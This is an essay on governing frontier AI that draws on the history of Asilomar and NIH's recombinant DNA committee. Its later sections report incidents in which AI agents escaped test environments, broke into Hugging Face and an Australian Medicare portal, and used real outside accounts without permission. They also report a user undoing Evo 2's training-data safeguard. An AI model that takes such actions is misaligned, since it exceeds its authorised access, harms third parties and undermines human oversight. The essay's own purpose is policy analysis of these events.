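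NIH faced a version of this difficulty and graded experiments anyway. Its early grades were guesses, and some look absurd now, but they were still useful because they were cautious and NIH could lower them later. An AI committee could do the same if it had containment it trusted for the worst cases, as biologists had with P4 laboratories.

The closest attempt to copy the biological levels came from researchers at the 2025 meeting, who proposed "data access levels" for AI models used in biology, with tighter restrictions on riskier models. They warned that these levels would not be enough without measures such as encryption and checks on users.

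They discussed the example of Evo 2, a model that can generate genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but within a month of publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the altered model on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The weakened *E. coli* strains used for biological containment also turned out, as Grace notes, to be less crippled than scientists had believed, but nobody was trying to make those bacteria strong again.

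Containment also suits research better than finished products. John Marken, who helped run the 2025 sessions on engineered organisms outside the laboratory, writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 approach fundamentally treated physical containment as safety. That approach makes little sense for a crop meant for open fields or a chatbot sold to the public. Grading in advance fits training runs and tests of unreleased models much better.

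Researchers should probably not grade the risk of their own experiments. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who raised the first alarm in 1971, told an interviewer that he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own work had been at stake. This is a good reason to have an outside committee, for AI as much as for biology.

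### Whether evidence accumulates under safeguards

NIH could loosen its rules because scientists kept studying the same organism. *E. coli* K-12 in 1981 was essentially the bacterium that volunteers had swallowed in earlier tests, so the old results still applied. But AI developers replace their models with more capable ones, so a reassuring test of one model is weaker evidence about its successor, which may have abilities the first lacked.

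Evidence about AI arrives quickly because companies release their models so soon. OpenAI had made GPT-4 public about a week before the institute called for a pause. Eight years passed between the moratorium letter and the approval of human insulin, and for most of that time the people at greatest risk were laboratory workers with some training. When a company learns about a model by releasing it, its users and everyone they affect are part of the test.

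Developers have trained many larger models since 2023 without the kind of catastrophe the signatories feared. This is some evidence of safety, but it is much weaker than the evidence for recombinant DNA because there have been so few trials. The calculation that limited the risk to about three in a million per clone would allow a risk of up to 6% per model if applied to fifty frontier models, and it would wrongly assume that later models are no more dangerous than earlier ones.

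Learning from experience also requires surviving the mistakes. Grace imagines that a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and that precautions halve the chance of escape. The precautions halve the harm if the organism causes a stomach ache, but if it destroys civilisation, they delay the destruction by about a month.

Opinion has moved in different directions in the two fields. Four years after the moratorium letter, several of its signers thought they had overestimated the danger. Two years after asking for a six-month pause, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed, but signatures don't measure risk, and the campaign's supporters were already worried. The case of Evo 2 is better evidence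 of risk, and it suggests that some safeguards on AI are easy to remove. But the biologists and computer scientists who met in 2025 also discussed real benefits, such as faster analysis of diseases.

### Whether public review earns trust without stopping progress

The institute argued in 2023 that stepping back to reassess can build trust and then speed up progress. The history of gene splicing gives some support to the claim about progress. LeRoy Walters, the ethicist who chaired the RAC, estimated the total delay at two or three years at most, and a large industry followed.

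Delay matters more in a close race. Because of the NIH rules, two European groups gained about a year on American companies working on hepatitis B. The institute answered that a six-month pause would be too short for others to catch up, but that depends on how far behind they are. A rival three months behind would catch up halfway through the pause. The signatories therefore wanted a pause that was verifiable and included all the key developers, which is more than the biologists of 1974 needed.

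Opinions differ on whether Asilomar earned trust. Berg told Grace that scientists won a lot of it by raising the alarm themselves and letting reporters attend. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* reports the opposite view from Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy. She says a purely technical focus "has exacerbated publics' disaffection with science", because people feel the effects of policies they had no chance to shape. An attendee from GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, found it surreal that nobody at the 2025 meeting asked why the public had lost trust.

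Berg was defending his own conference, and GMWatch has opposed the industry for years. None of them measured trust before and after. The best evidence is still from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a supporter and an opponent of the research both praised the lay review board. Its members had time and real influence over the decision. The biologists in 1975 and the AI researchers in 2017 did not give outsiders comparable time or influence.

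### Which premises hold

The precedent does not fit frontier AI in this respect, because private companies fund the research and nobody has the influence over it that NIH's funding gave it over recombinant DNA research in 1976. Control over computing power might become a substitute.

The other four hold in part. The risks of AI are similarly uncertain, but some harms are already well documented and some of the feared ones have no precedent. Reviewers could grade certain training runs and internal tests, though less reliably than NIH graded cloning experiments, and grading would do little for products already on sale. Evidence about AI accumulates faster than it did for gene splicing, but much of it comes from public use and goes out of date with the next model. Public review slowed gene splicing without stopping it. It is doubtful that the review at Asilomar earned trust, but more plausible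 that the one in Cambridge did.

The strongest objection to using the RAC as a model for frontier AI is that the committee relied on NIH funding for its influence. Scientists followed its rules largely because they needed NIH's money. AI companies could ignore the advice of an identical committee because it would have no such funding to withhold.

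## How existing review of frontier AI compares

Frontier AI companies already write rules for themselves. Their safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describe the tests a model must go through and the safeguards it needs as it becomes more capable. Other documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, describe how a model should behave. Companies also have rules for how staff use unreleased models, but they publish much less about these.

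Each company can rewrite these documents when it likes. Outsiders check parts of the companies' work, but no outside body debates and votes on rule changes in public the way the RAC did with the NIH Guidelines.

### Boards, trusts and consultations

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board and whose trustees are barred from directly owning company stock. In 2024 OpenAI said that a safety committee of its board could delay a model's release. These bodies have more formal power than the RAC, which could only advise. But they meet in private, so outsiders cannot find out who disagreed with a decision or why, whereas the RAC's split votes were public.

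Companies have also asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written. The company trained an experimental model on the public version and later added one of its principles, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution. More people took part than at NIH's 1976 hearing, but Anthropic decided what to adopt and did not have to respond to the suggestions it left out.

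### Outside testers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a testing environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the 38-page account OpenAI published in August. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, took part in the investigation. The public learned a good deal from OpenAI's account, but only because the company chose to publish it.

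Government institutes are more independent. The British government's AI Security Institute revealed on August 4 that, during its cybersecurity tests, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had twice taken unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. Rep. Casar's office notes in a letter to OpenAI that the agents did not need these actions to complete their task. The institute's work resembles Rowe and Martin's risk experiments more than the RAC's meetings, because it produces evidence about danger but does not set the rules.

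### The American framework

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, he told federal officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" received them. The developers and the government would choose those partners together.

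The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without existing authority from Congress or a new law.

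The government then used a different power on June 12, when it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, describes the administration's moves that month as limits on both the public release and the export of frontier models. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

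The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both conclude that the supposedly voluntary scheme amounts to licensing. In June, both leading companies limited access to models they had wanted to release, which supports that conclusion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also suggests that the government was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military uses of Claude. That is possible, but the timing and the dispute do not prove the motive.

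The administration finished the framework around August 1 but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Allen (2026) writes for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the public did not know what the framework contained, which companies had joined or what law it was based on.

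The group narrowed its request in September, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government had agreed to a deal over the documents. But on October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them:

- the framework itself, which is seven pages long
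- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model.

The government cited national security, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege, among other reasons. Commercial confidentiality is a plausible reason to withhold the emails, because the names came from companies' customer lists. The case for withholding the entire seven-page framework from the public is less clear, since it is officially voluntary and large AI companies have already read it. NIH, by contrast, let its critics see and attack the draft Guidelines before it issued them in 1976.

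### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act applies to developers whether or not they volunteer. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

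The companies may have a good defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, which does not obviously describe a test that reached real systems by mistake. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

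The AI Act covers products but may leave out research, almost the reverse of the NIH Guidelines, which covered research and left most commercial products to other agencies. That gap is serious for AI because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and the agents in these incidents did their damage before release.

The Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission to a model that might cause serious harm across the EU, but the Commission decides what to do about it. The Act also has a procedure for changing some rules. For example, it presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can change that number through a published legal act.

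### The five points compared

| | RAC around 1980 | US framework of 2026 | EU AI Act | Company bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Advice to an official who controlled grants | An executive order that disclaims licensing | Legislation | The company's own charter and policies |
| Outsiders with a vote | Scientists from outside NIH and public members | None known | None, though independent scientists advise | Some directors and trustees |
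| Open sessions and records | Mostly open, with closed sessions for trade secrets | Text and participants secret | Public rules, but mostly confidential investigations | Private meetings and selected reports |
| Reach over those who do not volunteer | NIH-funded institutions only | None on paper, but the government has limited releases and exports | Developers who offer models in the EU, with research exempt | None outside the company |
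| Procedure for changing the rules | Public notice, comment, a committee vote and the Director's decision | None published | Legislation and published acts of the Commission | The company decides |

The EU has stronger legal authority and wider reach than the RAC had, but the RAC's debate was more open and outsiders had more of a vote. The American framework is weak on all five points as a public procedure, although the government has had much influence over releases in practice.

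American states may also act after something has gone wrong. Fifteen state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI in August that they intended to take "decisive action" over the July breach. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful, as it did for Eli Lilly, but they cannot know from it in advance which precautions would be enough.

### The Australian Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Somebody had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament, to reconstruct what followed.

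The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The company's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. On September 10 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, about a "security vulnerability", using an inbox for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia noticed the email about 36 hours later.

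| Stage of the delay | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 | No more than 54 |
| From the record to the email | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

If a law had required OpenAI to report an incident within three days of finding it, the email would have arrived by August 15, cutting at least 26 days from the 92-day delay. The owners could then have closed the hole sooner, leaving less time for anyone else to find and use it. But the longest part of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach, so a reporting deadline would not have shortened that part. To shorten it, the company would have had to watch its agents more closely while they were running.

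The last nine days were the government's responsibility. A reporting law would have to name an office that monitors incoming reports and knows whom to contact. The Australian government recognised this when it ordered a review. The *Terms of Reference*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), cover reporting thresholds and pathways as well as the duties of AI companies.

The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10. The review asked the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no starting date. The Express Tribune's headline, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), therefore slightly overstates what has happened so far. The government plans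 to introduce a bill in 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes two further recommendations. One is to explore legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, which resembles the confidential reporting in NIH's 2026 draft policy. The other is to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The second could undermine the first, because a company that fears prosecution will want to disclose less. The government could limit this problem by protecting companies that report promptly but not those that conceal incidents.

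According to Fortune (2026), no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like these, although the EU's AI Act might, since it requires developers to report serious incidents. OpenAI is planning a voluntary disclosure scheme. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that legislators should expand the existing transparency laws. Someone would also have to check that companies comply with a legal duty to report, as NIH learned from the missing gene therapy reports.

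### Proposals for a standing body

Most proposals call for regulators rather than public review committees. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has promised an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties". His government is considering requiring companies to maintain security throughout development, allow independent evaluation of their models, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. Publishing the frameworks would let the public read the companies' own rules, but the government has not said whether outsiders would vote on changes to them or watch the regulator's meetings.

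In 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent oversight body license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. Under their outline, the body could audit companies, and its staff would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules. LawAI, an AI law research institute, wants mandatory incident reports, government power to investigate serious cases and more information about how companies use models internally. That information would cover models like the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

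None of these plans has the RAC's combination of outside members, open debate and votes on rules. The "adopt or explain" duty that the President's Commission proposed for federal agencies in 1982 comes closer. An AI version could apply that duty to companies. A developer that wanted to weaken its safety framework would publish the change and the evidence for it. A committee would question the change in public and vote, and the developer would have to answer the committee's advice in writing.

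### What could be copied

A company could copy several of the RAC's features on its own. It could give notice before it changes a safety framework, accept comments, publish the evidence for loosening a rule, let outsiders vote on advice, and publish minutes. The main drawback is that the company could drop the procedure as soon as the advice became inconvenient.

Like NIH in 1974, the American government could probably set up an advisory committee on AI without a new law. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would then require most of the committee's meetings to be open to the public. The committee could advise, for example, on the threshold for a covered model or on when the government should ask a company to delay a release. Its advice would not be binding. The government could make following it a condition of federal contracts, but a company could avoid that condition by giving up the contracts.

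Other features need legislation. Without it, a committee could not demand documents from an unwilling company, inspect its internal tests, set deadlines for reporting incidents or punish anyone who ignored them. Legislation could also make the committee harder to abolish. A president could close an AI committee that existed only by executive order as easily as NIH closed NExTRAC.

### Secrecy, security, speed and capture

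Companies have legitimate secrets, such as customer lists and training methods. Closing whole sessions drove some RAC members away, so an AI committee should close only the parts about methods and customers. It could discuss in public what a model can do, what the company tested and which safeguard it wants to drop, since these matter most to people outside the company.

The security objection is stronger than it was for most gene splicing. A detailed description of how a model breaks into a server may help a criminal do the same, and a hostile government could learn from a published threshold what the American tests miss. A few members with security clearances could examine that material and tell the rest of the committee whether it supports a proposed rule. The public would have to trust those members, which is a real drawback. But the need to keep the tests secret does not justify hiding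 who makes the decision, how a company can appeal or what law allows the government to delay a release.

Public review can also be too slow. The RAC and NIH took about four months to approve Lilly's first increase in volume and more than eight months to approve the frost experiment. The American framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model. A committee that met four times a year could not review every release. AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that standards shaped by practitioners adapt better to changing technology than a government licensing system.

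This is a good argument against sending each model to a committee, but a weaker one against reviewing the companies' rules. NIH changed its Guidelines often once it had a regular procedure for doing so. Officials or companies could make urgent decisions about a particular model and explain them to the committee afterwards. Congress could speed up a regulator further by exempting it from notice-and-comment procedures, but people would then lose their chance to object before a rule took effect.

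The hardest objection to answer is capture, in which an interest group or a politician comes to control a public body. Many of the people who understand frontier AI work for the companies, used to work for them or hope to. AEI warns that licensing can protect established firms from newer competitors. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, worries more about the government. If a company cannot earn money from a model until the White House approves it, officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety.

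Both dangers already exist under the secret framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that few open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, got a preview. Public rules would remove that particular advantage. Open votes would also make it easier to spot favours for one company or threats against another, and an advisory committee could not sell licences because it would have no power to grant them.

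Openness would not be enough if one official could appoint every member, as the NIH Director could by 2014. Congress could divide the appointments among several institutions, fix the members' terms and bar anyone with a current financial interest from voting. That bar would exclude some of the most knowledgeable people, so the committee would have to question company researchers as witnesses, as the RAC questioned the Pennsylvania team after Jesse Gelsinger's death.
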